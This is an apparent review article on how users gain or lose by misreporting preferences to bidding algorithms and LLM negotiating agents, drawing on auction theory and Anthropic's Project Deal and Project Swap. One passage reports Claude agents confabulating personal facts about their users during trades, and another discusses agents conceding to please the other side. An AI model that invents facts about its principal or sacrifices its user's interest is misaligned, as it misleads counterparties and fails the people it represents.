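The reversal also depends on how the algorithms learn. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that the loser in a second-price auction keeps underbidding if the winner's algorithm learns at least as fast, but that the loser's bids converge to its reported value if its own algorithm learns strictly faster. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found truthful bidding when values change from one auction to the next, because each bidder then wins sometimes and keeps getting useful feedback. The underbidding result is therefore most relevant to markets like online advertising, where thousands of auctions can take place before an advertiser's value changes.

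Other learning rules can reverse the result again. Aggarwal and colleagues cite experiments in which bidders colluded in first-price auctions and bid truthfully in second-price ones. These bidders used Q-learning, which updates only its estimate for the action it has just tried.

A seller can also change the auction. Aggarwal and colleagues add a little randomness in a way that makes bidding the true value strictly better than any other bid. The losing algorithm then learns to bid its value. The randomness sometimes lets the lower bidder win, but over enough auctions the seller can earn more than in a second-price auction with a minimum price.

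Many advertisers give their delegate a budget instead of a value for each item. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, show that neither first-price nor second-price auctions then guarantee that an advertiser does best by reporting truthfully, even if every delegate bids optimally for the budget it is given. In their second-price example, an advertiser with a budget of 20 wants as much advertising value as it can buy. If it reports 20, the bids can settle so that it wins two slots worth 42.1 for about 19. If it reports 10, the bids settle differently and the rival can no longer afford a third slot. The advertiser then wins all three, worth 72.1, for 10, so it gains by understating its budget.

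### Sending a more aggressive delegate

The idea that a principal can gain from a delegate with different goals is older than bidding software. Economists developed Schelling's point about sending a less desperate bargainer into a theory of *strategic delegation*. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) studied owners who care only about profit and hire managers to compete for them. An owner may earn more profit by rewarding the manager for output or sales as well as profit, because rivals who expect the manager to produce more will produce less.

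Kolumbus and Nisan find the same effect with learning algorithms. In their example, two firms each have a true cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their combined output. Each firm reports a cost to its algorithm, which then chooses the firm's output.

| Reported costs | Outputs | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
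| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

In the second row, one firm understates its cost. Its algorithm produces too much for the firm's real cost, but the rival's algorithm cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32. In the last row, which is the equilibrium of the meta-game, both firms understate their costs and earn less than if both had told the truth.

Reporting a cost of 0.4 has the same effect as a contract like those Fershtman and Judd studied. A manager whose pay puts 80% of the weight on profit and 20% on sales revenue counts all of the revenue but only 80% of the cost, and so behaves as if a unit cost 0.4. An economist who estimated costs from output would conclude that both firms had costs of 0.4 and would see no sign of a mistake.

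Misreporting does not always hurt the users as a group. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any outcome that cannot be improved for one party without harming another can become the only equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan also give a two-player game in which misreporting leaves both users better off than honesty would.

In another of their games, a variant of matching pennies, the users' true parameters are 2 and 3, but in equilibrium they declare 3 and 1/3. Their average payoffs are 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had told the truth, so someone who checked only the payoffs would not notice that both declarations were false.

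### Splitting 100 by the Nash bargaining rule

A bargaining example shows how a user can gain by misstating her attitude to risk. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the split that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains over having no deal. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 and both get zero without a deal. The user is cautious, with utility x^0.5 for an amount x, and her rival is risk-neutral. The rule maximises

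x^0.5 × (100 − x)

which is largest when 100 − x = 2x. The user gets 33.3 and the rival gets 66.7.

If the user's delegate represents her as risk-neutral, the rule maximises x × (100 − x) instead, and she gets 50. Her true utility rises from about 5.8 to 7.1, but the split now suggests that she is as comfortable with risk as her rival.

More generally, if two parties claim utilities x^r and x^s, the first gets 100 × r/(r + s). This share rises with r whatever the other party claims, so each should claim the highest r the rule allows. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) established this kind of result for a single good. If the rule does not let parties claim to enjoy risk, both claim to be risk-neutral and split the 100 equally, however cautious they really are.

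With several goods, the parties can also misstate which goods they want. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that the outcome can still reflect their true tastes. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, one possible result is the division they would reach if they had equal budgets and traded at market prices according to those tastes.

The Nash rule always produces a deal, so pretending to be risk-neutral doesn't hurt the user. In a real negotiation, a delegate told to act risk-neutral or patient might hold out too long and lose a deal that the user badly wanted. Patience matters in the kind of supply-chain bargaining that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies.

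### What a useful misstatement requires

In the classic models, delegation gives a strategic advantage only if the other side knows what the delegate is trying to do. A rival firm cuts its output only if it expects the aggressive manager to produce more. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that secret contracts lose most of their strategic effect. Kolumbus and Nisan's users can keep what they report to their own algorithms secret and still influence the rival's algorithm, because it reacts to a long record of actual bids. In a single negotiation, the other side has no such record.

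A language model can make its strategy visible by writing a program that plays for it, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). In an open-source game, the other players can read the program, so they don't have to rely on the agent's promises.

Visibility matters even more if the user wants the agent to have a goal that she doesn't share. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers an agent facing someone who threatens real harm unless the agent gives something up. The user makes the agent care as much about preventing an event that is harmless to her as about preventing the real harm. If the threatener threatens that event instead and carries it out, the user loses nothing. This works only if the threatener believes that the agent has the extra goal. An observer who inferred the user's preferences from the agent's concessions would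 conclude that she feared the harmless event.

Users may also misstate a value to keep the true one secret, because a delegate that has only a false reservation value cannot leak it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that when a delegate leaks information, the harm comes from how the other side responds.

The delegate must also follow the instruction predictably. Kolumbus and Nisan's algorithms treat a reported value just as they would a true one. Users of the older language models would also have to correct for the models' tendency to underbid. The second-price result also requires delegates that learn from past auctions, and GPT-4o showed no clear sign of doing so.

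Finally, the user has to work out which misreport benefits her. If her value is 0.4, she gains from exaggerating it in the second-price auction only if the rival reports somewhat less than 0.8, because the average price is at least about half the rival's report. If the rival reports 1 and she reports much more, she wins at a price of at least about 0.5 and loses money. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) describes this calculation as a burden on users and offers an algorithm that makes it largely pointless. Over T auctions, the total gain from any misreport grows no faster than the square root of T, so the gain per auction shrinks towards zero as T grows.

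### Misreporting to a language model

Dube tested whether users would have a reason to misreport their values to language models. Twenty-five models from five companies each bid for a client in a first-price auction against one rival, whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. The prompt told the models to maximise the client's expected profit, for which the best bid is half the client's value. Seventeen models bid half of whatever value Dube reported, up to a ceiling of 300, so their clients would do best to report their true values.

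Dube then added a rule outside the models that reduced the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of its size. If a client values the item at 200 and reports this honestly, the model bids 100, the rule cuts the bid to 64, and the client's average profit is 29.0. If the client instead reports 380, the model bids 190, the rule cuts the bid to 100, and the average profit is 33.3. With all 25 models, clients could have earned more by misreporting their values. For the seventeen models that bid half the reported value, the most profitable report averaged 1.76 times the true value.

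The models had no information about the rule, so the experiment shows how restricting a loyal delegate can give its user a reason to lie, but it does not measure the effect of any company's safety training. The rival's bids came from a fixed distribution, so the client, unlike Kolumbus and Nisan's users, could not gain by influencing a learning rival.

Dube proves that this kind of restriction involves a trade-off. If it moves the honest bid away from the best one but some other report can still produce the best one, the user gains by lying. A strict cap at 40 removes that incentive, because no report can produce a higher bid, but it reduced clients' profit by an average of 16.2.

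Dube told five models about the original rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 then adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected, which left their clients with more to gain from misreporting than before.

Letting the models choose from a menu of allowed bids worked better. The choices were a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four of the five models chose half, so their clients had no reason to lie. GPT-4o usually chose three quarters, so its client would do best to report about two thirds of the true value.

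## Claude agents trading employees' belongings and books

In the auction experiments, each model received a number for the item's value. People who want to sell an old bike or find a novel for the summer rarely have such a number, so a delegate has to find out what they want before it can bargain for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried this with 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. For one week in December 2025, they let Claude models buy and sell real belongings for them, then met to hand over the goods.

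### One group of people in four markets

Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers went into their agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Participants could not step in once trading began, and the agents never asked them to approve a deal.

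Everyone had $100 to spend. Anthropic later paid this out as a gift card, plus what the person's agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The agents traded on the company's Slack, where they took turns in random order to list items, make offers and close deals in ordinary language.

Anthropic ran four markets at once with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000.

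Random assignment changed which model represented a participant but not the participant's instructions. Many participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and both agents worked from the same interview and traded the same belongings. A systematic difference between the Opus and Haiku results therefore can't come from what those people wanted.

### What the stronger model gained

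In the mixed markets, people completed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in about 5.4.

Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical sale price.

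Some price gaps between Opus and Haiku were much wider. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus opened the ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku opened at $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Both agents worked from the same interview with the owner, so the owner's wishes can't explain why Haiku opened $20 lower.

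An economist who saw only the two bike sales might infer that the owner's reservation value had dropped, even though both sales involved the same bike and the same owner in the same week.

It is harder to tell whether Haiku bargained badly or was pursuing a different goal. If it had simply preferred low prices, it would have done worse as a seller and better as a buyer, but it did worse in both roles. Either weak bargaining or a disposition to please the other side, which Li and Shi blame for many failures of loyalty, would produce that pattern. Coaching Haiku on opening offers and concessions might distinguish between these explanations, much as explaining the payment rule helped to do for the auction bidders.

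The price figures cover only items that sold, and the agents chose whom to deal with, so the random draw doesn't remove all bias from them. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the figures may overstate its effect on the price of a given deal. Opus was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell an item, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Participants who saw both sets of results

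In the survey, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and ranked the results. Twenty-eight of them had been represented by Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and eleven the Haiku results, a split that could easily occur by chance. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

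Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, and warns that the same could happen in real markets. The fairness ratings support this, although judging a price fair is slightly different from not noticing a disadvantage. Someone can find both $38 and $65 fair for an old bike that needs repairs without asking whether a better agent would have got a higher price.

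The rankings are weaker evidence. Seventeen of 28 participants (61%) preferred what Opus got them, but even if 61% of all users did, a sample of this size would usually fail to detect that preference. The eleven who preferred Haiku's results were not necessarily mistaken. The experimenters measured success by prices and numbers of deals, but the agents got different things in different markets, and a person who got the bike she wanted for a few dollars too much may reasonably prefer that to a bargain on a lamp.

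### Asking prices and bargaining style

Participants could also tell Claude how to bargain. One wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Another was trading with coworkers and wanted to seem nice and "not a haggler". Accepting a less favorable price may have been part of that person's goal, and an agent that got them another $5 by haggling would have served them worse.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's. But they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and adjusting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was also not significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether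 an item sold.

The prices people stated had only a weak effect on the prices they got, and the negotiating style they asked for had no detectable effect. This may be because a model can copy a price straight into a listing, but it has to turn "negotiate hard" into opening offers, concessions and refusals, and its own habits can affect each of these.

A high asking price doesn't reveal why the seller chose it. Suppose three people each ask $80 for a lamp. The first is fond of her lamp and would rather keep it than take less. The second would sell for $40 but wrongly believes that such lamps sell for $80. The third knows the market and would take $30, but asks $80 to leave room for haggling. Their agents could post identical listings, even though the first seller's price reflects a preference, the second's a mistake and the third's a deliberate overstatement. Sellers in Project Deal also had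 minimum prices, but a seller who expects her agent to make concessions can inflate her minimum too.

People who want hard bargaining may express it partly by naming a high price. Adjusting for asking prices also removes that part, so the comparison covers only tone and tactics.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a large one. In the table, the p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. The last column, calculated approximately from the estimate and the p-value, gives the range of true effects that the data do not rule out at the usual 5% level.

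| Comparison | Effect on price | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus sells instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus buys instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Seller asks for aggression, adjusted for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Buyer asks for aggression | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Aggressive instructions may have saved buyers as much as $3.30 per item, more than the estimated saving from using Opus, or cost them as much as $4.50. The true discount would have had to be about $5.60, nearly half the median price, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The figure for sellers needs extra caution because Anthropic gives it in dollars but describes the outcome as a share of the gap between asking and minimum prices.

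The four markets produced 782 deals, but the comparison of bargaining styles rests on at most 69 people's requests, because each person's style request stayed the same in all four markets while the model changed. Anthropic also assigned the models at random but let people choose their own bargaining style, and people who ask for a tough agent may differ from others in what they own and how badly they want to sell it.

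Anthropic writes that model quality mattered much more than prompting in this experiment. The estimates differ in that direction, but their ranges overlap too much to establish it. The company acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

One participant's agent is good evidence that the agents did not simply ignore what people said about style. Rowan asked for a really dramatic negotiator who talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent advertised a toy dog with a lament about drought and dust storms. It stayed in character while haggling over the folding bike, where it answered a price of $75 with an offer of $55 and tearfully settled at $65.

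The cowboy persona shows that an instruction about style can change what an agent writes, but style affects the price only if the other agent responds by conceding more. Opus and Haiku sellers may have conceded no more to aggressive buyers than to polite ones. Comparing the opening offers and concessions of aggressive agents with those of the others would show whether the aggressive agents failed to bargain harder or their counterparts failed to respond. It would also test whether the cowboy was typical, since playing one theatrical character is easier than following a general instruction to be tough.

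An agent can also carry out a style faithfully and still bargain badly. In his first post about a bike, the cowboy announced that he had up to $100 for the right one. Everyone knew the budget, but a careful buyer would not have volunteered that he was willing to spend all of it on a bike.

### Nineteen ping-pong balls

One participant, Mikaela, told her agent it could buy itself one gift for under $5. Another employee's agent was advertising 19 ping-pong balls as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility". Mikaela's agent offered $3, repeated the phrase, and wrote that the balls were exactly the kind of "delightfully weird thing" it would want. This happened in the real market, so the buyer was Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic is keeping the balls in the office on Claude's behalf.

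Mikaela's instruction set the price limit and the recipient but left the choice of item to the model, so the ping-pong balls were a default. Given an open invitation to please itself, the model chose a specific item instead of declining or buying something for Mikaela. The sales record alone could be misleading, since it might lead someone to conclude that Mikaela plays table tennis. Her preference was to give the model a treat, and the agent satisfied it.

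The purchase is very weak evidence that the model has a preference of its own. It was one choice from whatever was on sale for under $5. The advertisement, which a Claude agent wrote, may have mattered more than the balls, since the buyer's message reused its wording. The model may have bought what a whimsical AI would buy in a story, or what it expected Mikaela and her colleagues to find charming. The reason it gave was also part of a sales pitch, since it came in a message meant to win over the seller.

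Mikaela's interview also supplied the instructions for her agents in the other three markets, so one check is whether they bought anything similar there. A better test would offer a model the same list many times, with the order and the descriptions changed. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* describes a test of this kind from October 2026, though the models were choosing for an unnamed shopper whose tastes they knew nothing about. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were each shown the same 20 products 50 times for each of six searches. Claude Opus 5 chose the same medium-roast coffee 48 times out of 50. Across the six searches, each model's favourite product took between 67% and 94% of its picks on average, but all three models never had the same favourite in any search.

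That kind of repetition can establish a stable default and show that it differs between models. It can also show when choices depend on how the options are presented. In eight skincare searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the catalogue's top product 28 times out of 80 when it was first in the list and 11 times out of 80 when it was last. If a model kept choosing ping-pong balls for itself however the list was arranged and described, it would have a trained disposition that an as-if utility could summarise. Its choices alone couldn't show whether having the balls would make it better off.

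### What the agents did not know about their users

Another employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a second copy is worth much less to someone who has the first. Anyone using revealed-preference analysis would correctly infer from the purchase that he liked the snowboard a lot, but would also infer that he wanted another one, which he probably didn't. The short interviews often left out facts like this, and nobody could correct an agent once trading had started.

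Agents could also invent facts about their users. Two agents were arranging a free day out with one employee's dog when one apologised for its slow replies, saying it had been busy since moving into a new place, where it now had a "conversation-starting chair". Anthropic describes such details as confabulated and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agent made up the story, but someone reading the negotiation might think the user had lied. It did no harm here, and the humans and the dog had their day out, but an invented deadline or rival offer could have changed a price.

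### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) measured how well the agents knew their users. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on an open floor to find each employee a book they would enjoy. The French technology site Clubic reports 201 participants.

Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the agent's ranking for that person. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45 possible, compared with 50% for guessing. The company calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but the agent still ranked the book its user liked less above the other on about 18 pairs.

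Anthropic then ran each trading floor again dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic reports that half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than the cooperative ones, and agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on Haiku. *AI ska förhandla din lön*, from the Swedish business site Realtid, gives the scale as 0 to 1 and describes the gain from the stronger model as six times the gain from ruthless instructions.

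According to Clubic, this score comes from Claude's ranking of the books, not the participants' own. The 0.12 therefore measures how much better Opus was at getting books that Claude thought a person would like, rather than how much better off that person was. When an agent swaps one book for another that it ranks higher, and the two are a typical pair, the user prefers the new book 61% of the time. Out of 100 such swaps, 61 help and 39 hurt, for a net gain of 22, compared with 100 if the ranking were perfect. Users probably agree more often when the agent ranks one book far above the other, so the loss may be smaller in practice. Still, a stronger bargainer using the same ranking will also be better at getting books that the ranking wrongly favors.

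The agents may have taken considerable notice of the instruction even though it had little effect on the score. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. If such concessions are uncommon, doubling them barely changes the average. For example, if 4% of ruthless agents and 8% of cooperative agents made one, and each concession lowered the score by half a point, the cooperative agents' average would be exactly 0.02 points lower. Because the cooperative agents were also told to look after other people's results, a lower score for their own user is partly a sign that they followed instructions.

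The comparison between 0.12 and 0.02 also depends on which models and instructions Anthropic chose. Going from Haiku to Opus is a large change, while both sets of instructions asked the agent to get its user a good book. An order to accept the first offer would surely have had a larger effect. The instructions also included what people said about their reading, and changing that would change which books the agent pursued. The finding that the model matters more than the instruction therefore applies only to instructions about bargaining style. Both projects used only Claude models, so the model effects don't include differences between companies.

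### Three ways to come home with the wrong book

Suppose a reader likes book A best and B second, and her agent brings back B although A was available. The agent may have had a poor model of her preferences and ranked B first. It may have ranked A first but bargained badly, losing the book with a clumsy offer. Or it may have been able to get A but left it for someone who would otherwise have had nothing, which means it was pursuing a different goal. The final allocation is the same in all three cases, but Project Swap has a separate comparison that bears on each explanation.

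| Explanation | What to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge of the user | The agent's ranking with the user's own | Same order on 61% of pairs |
| Poor bargaining | Different models with the same instructions | Opus scored 0.12 higher than Haiku |
| A different goal | Different instructions with the same model | Ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher, and cooperative ones accepted lower-ranked books twice as often |

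The comparison between models doesn't fully isolate bargaining skill. If Haiku tends to give way to be agreeable, some of the 0.12 difference reflects goals rather than skill. Counting how often each model turned down an available book that it ranked higher would help show how much, because turning down such a book shows that the agent has a goal other than the best result for its user. An agent that never gets the offer may just be bad at trading.

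Anthropic reports that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Better negotiating would not fix that, but a longer interview might, unless the user misstates her tastes. For example, an employee may tell the company's own model that she loves Tolstoy because it sounds better than thrillers, and then rank the ten books the same way. The agent's ranking would closely match hers, but she would end up with a novel she never reads.

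Realtid reports that the researchers compare AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. The ranking exercise could be that test if it took place before trading. The user and the agent would each rank the same ten items, and the agent would ask more questions where the two lists differed.

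## Negotiations in which many people wrote the instructions

In Project Deal, the bargaining style that people asked for had no detectable effect on prices, but Anthropic had built the agents' instructions from short interviews. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write the instructions themselves. The agents all had the same task and ran on the same model, yet their results differed widely, mostly depending on who had written the instructions.

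### One used car and 299 authors

Each participant wrote two "strategic playbooks", one for an agent buying a used car and one for an agent selling it. The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles and no accidents. The seller could trade it in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so those were their reservation values. A deal therefore created a surplus of $4,000. At a price of $19,500, for example, the buyer gained $2,500 and the seller $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

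Each participant's bonus depended only on the surplus their agents won. Imas and colleagues averaged the gains of a person's buyer and seller agents and divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents took half the surplus in both roles earned $2. Participants could test their playbooks in as many simulated negotiations as they liked before submitting them.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives the sample and the main results. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter, but its central figures match Bronevetsky's notes on the talk *Agentic Interactions* (2026), which Imas gave in January. According to eLLMo, 299 people wrote playbooks, while a comparison group of 304 haggled over the same car themselves. The researchers put every playbook into the same template and had each buyer's agent meet many sellers' agents, for up to 12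 rounds of offers each time.

About 35% of the deals between people split the surplus equally, compared with about 14% of the deals between agents, and in a fair number of the agents' negotiations the seller's agent got almost nothing. Delegation had a smaller effect on the overall spread of outcomes, raising the variance by 16.5% and so the standard deviation by only about 8%.

Every buyer had the same alternative at $22,000, but an economist who saw only the prices might conclude that a buyer who paid $21,000 valued the car more than one who paid $19,000.

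### How much the author explains

Two agents with identical instructions will not always strike the same deal, because a model's replies are partly random. Imas and colleagues compared how each agent did against many counterparties, to separate the effect of the person who wrote its instructions from this randomness and from chance in which counterparties it faced.

Suppose Ann's agent buys from one seller's agent at $19,000 and from another's at $20,000, while Bob's agent pays the same two $20,000 and $21,000. Bob's agent always pays $1,000 more than Ann's, and the second seller always gets $1,000 more than the first, so the separate effects of the buyer and the seller who wrote the instructions explain all of the variation in price. If Bob's agent instead paid $21,000 to the first seller and $20,000 to the second, those separate effects would explain only half of the variation. The other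 half would depend on which buyer's agent met which seller's.

In the experiment, who wrote the buyer's playbook and who wrote the seller's together explained about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. The remaining 27% came from particular pairings and from the model's randomness. The comparison group can't provide a matching figure for people, because each person bargained with only one partner, so her effect can't be separated from her partner's.

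Each person submitted only one playbook per role, so this calculation cannot separate the effect of the person from the effect of the particular text. If someone happened to write a good phrase that she would never have thought of again, its effect still counts as hers. Collecting several playbooks from each person, written on different days, would show how much of the effect comes from the person.

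Characteristics that the researchers measured separately give better evidence about the people. They collected demographics, personality scores, attitudes to risk and delay, choices in economic games, and negotiating experience. Together these explained about 17% of the variation, and Bronevetsky lists demographics, choices in games, and negotiating experience as the strongest predictors. An embedding, which is a numerical summary of the playbooks' text, explained 63%.

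Those two figures add up to 80%, more than the 73% attributed to the people who wrote the instructions. If all three are shares of the same variation, the contributions of traits and text must overlap. That makes sense, because nobody told the agents anything about the writers, so a writer's traits could affect a deal only through the instructions.

### How a trait can get into a price

Someone who dislikes conflict might write "be friendly and find a price that works for both sides", and her agent might take this as permission to concede early. She never said she would accept less money, and the bonus gave her no reason to.

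Limits can also reflect an author's traits. Suppose a cautious author tells her buying agent never to pay more than $20,000 for something worth $22,000 to her. Without this limit, the agent would reach a deal with every seller at an average price of $20,500, for an average gain of $1,500. With it, the agent pays an average of $19,500 when the seller gives in, for an average gain of $2,500, and otherwise gains nothing. The limit raises her average gain only if more than 60% of sellers give in, since 0.6 × $2,500 = $1,500. Whether she gains from her caution therefore depends on what other people wrote in their playbooks.

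In an ordinary market, such a limit could reflect a preference, a mistake or a deliberate misstatement, like the $80 asking price for the lamp. The experiment's bonus rule makes a preference unlikely, because every buyer gained from any price below $22,000. The person who wrote the limit may instead have wrongly believed that no seller would hold out for more, or have understated her limit so that the agent would bargain harder.

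People writing instructions also leave things out. Someone who has rarely haggled may not think to say what the agent should do in the last round, or whether it may mention the dealer's price. The model then falls back on its defaults, so its training has more influence when the instructions are thin. Bronevetsky's notes call prompts bad when they set rigid boundaries, such as a maximum price, and good when they explain the strategy and the overall goal.

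Imas and colleagues call this danger *specification hazard*. An instruction is an incomplete contract, and the principal cannot see what objective the agent will pursue in situations the instruction does not cover. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent that is told to "get the best deal possible" and might take that as a reason to avoid conflict or to finish quickly.

### Preferences or skill at writing prompts

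Imas and colleagues argue that individual tastes, including attitudes to risk, should not affect the outcomes, because everyone had the same goal and information. They attribute part of the variation in outcomes to *machine fluency*, the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's objective. According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people's characteristics predict their fluency.

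The results for men and women are also evidence against the idea that people simply transfer their preferences to their agents. eLLMo reports that women got worse results than men when they sold the car themselves, but that women's selling agents did better than men's. If women had simply cared less about the price and written that into their playbooks, their agents should have done worse too. The reversal could reflect a difference in how men and women wrote instructions, or a social pressure that affects people when they haggle in person but not when they delegate.

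According to eLLMo, participants instructed their buying agents more effectively than their selling agents. This could mean skill depends on the task, but the model might also concede more readily as a seller. Because the two sides were dividing a fixed sum, that tendency would produce the same gap even if people wrote both playbooks equally well.

Using better models made little difference to the outcomes, which suggests that the spread did not come from weak models misreading clumsy playbooks. This is consistent with Project Deal, where Opus gained an advantage over agents running on Haiku, because improvements can cancel out when both sides get a better model. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* did find that models from different companies take different shares under the same prompt.

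The experiment doesn't rule out preferences entirely. With about $2 at stake, a person who feels uncomfortable about pushing the other side for a better deal might give up 50 cents to avoid it. The fall in equal splits suggests that few people who wrote instructions felt this strongly, or that those who did left it out of their instructions.

eLLMo calls the whole 83% of the variation that measured traits leave unexplained "machine fluency", but 27 percentage points of the total variation have no link to the people who wrote the instructions. That leaves at most 56 points for machine fluency, and these also reflect knowledge of bargaining, effort spent on test runs and lucky phrasing. If the same people bargained both in person and through agents, researchers could identify those who bargain well but write poor instructions.

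To test whether people's preferences affect the deals their agents make, an experimenter would have to give people different preferences. Half of the instruction writers could earn their bonus for surplus and the other half for equal splits. If preferences affect the deals, the two groups' deals should differ. Bronevetsky's notes suggest that outcomes would vary much more if principals wanted different things, and that agents trained specifically to negotiate might vary less because they would respond to the principal's main directives and not to her phrasing.

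People can also influence a deal without writing any instructions. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a model whose prompt the researchers wrote. The model suggested trades in one version, commented on players' own ideas in another, and could act for them in the third. Players often changed or ignored its advice in the first two versions, and groups earned significantly more only when they could delegate. Yet 44% of players liked the version that suggested trades best, and 19% the one that could act for them. The researchers had fixed what the chips were worth to each player, so players' changes to the advice can't reflect a taste for certain chips, but they may reflect caution, a wish to stay in control or misjudgement.

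### A competition with 180,000 negotiations

A competition held in February 2025 offered prizes, which gave people a stronger reason to write effective instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), published in *PNAS* in 2026, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 278 entrants, each of whom wrote a prompt that had to work in any role. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role, which made 180,098 negotiations.

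All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Before each entrant's text, the researchers told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice that followed. In pilot tests, this made the agents follow entrants' advice more closely. This instruction can only partly suppress the model's trained dispositions, because the model still has to draw on its training where the advice leaves gaps.

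The table shows averages for individual agents. In the price negotiations, the result is how much better the price was than the agent's alternative to a deal. In the contract negotiations, it is the number of points the agent earned.

| Exercise | Average deal rate | Lowest and highest deal rates | Lowest and highest average results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | 9% and 96% | $3.46 and $61.29 |
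| Chair | 68% | 40% and 86% | $9.80 and $49.13 |
| Employment contract | 69% | 44% and 84% | 1,258 and 1,882 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | 39% and 87% | 1,378 and 2,460 points |

Since the agents shared a model and faced the same field of opponents, these gaps must come almost entirely from the prompts.

### Warmth, dominance and impasses

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with the model's scores.

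Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in every kind of negotiation. In the contract negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more points overall because they avoided impasses. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned slightly fewer points, while dominant agents claimed more value.

The scoring rule shows how this can happen. An agent that failed to agree on a contract received 500 points, so its average was

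(deal rate) × (points per deal) + (1 − deal rate) × 500

Suppose an agent earns 500 points whenever it fails to reach a deal. A warm agent that reaches a deal 75% of the time and earns 2,200 points per deal averages 1,775 points per negotiation. A tougher agent that reaches a deal only 60% of the time would need 2,625 points per deal to match that average. If it earned 2,400 points per deal, it would average less than the warm agent, but an observer who saw only the signed contracts would rank it higher.

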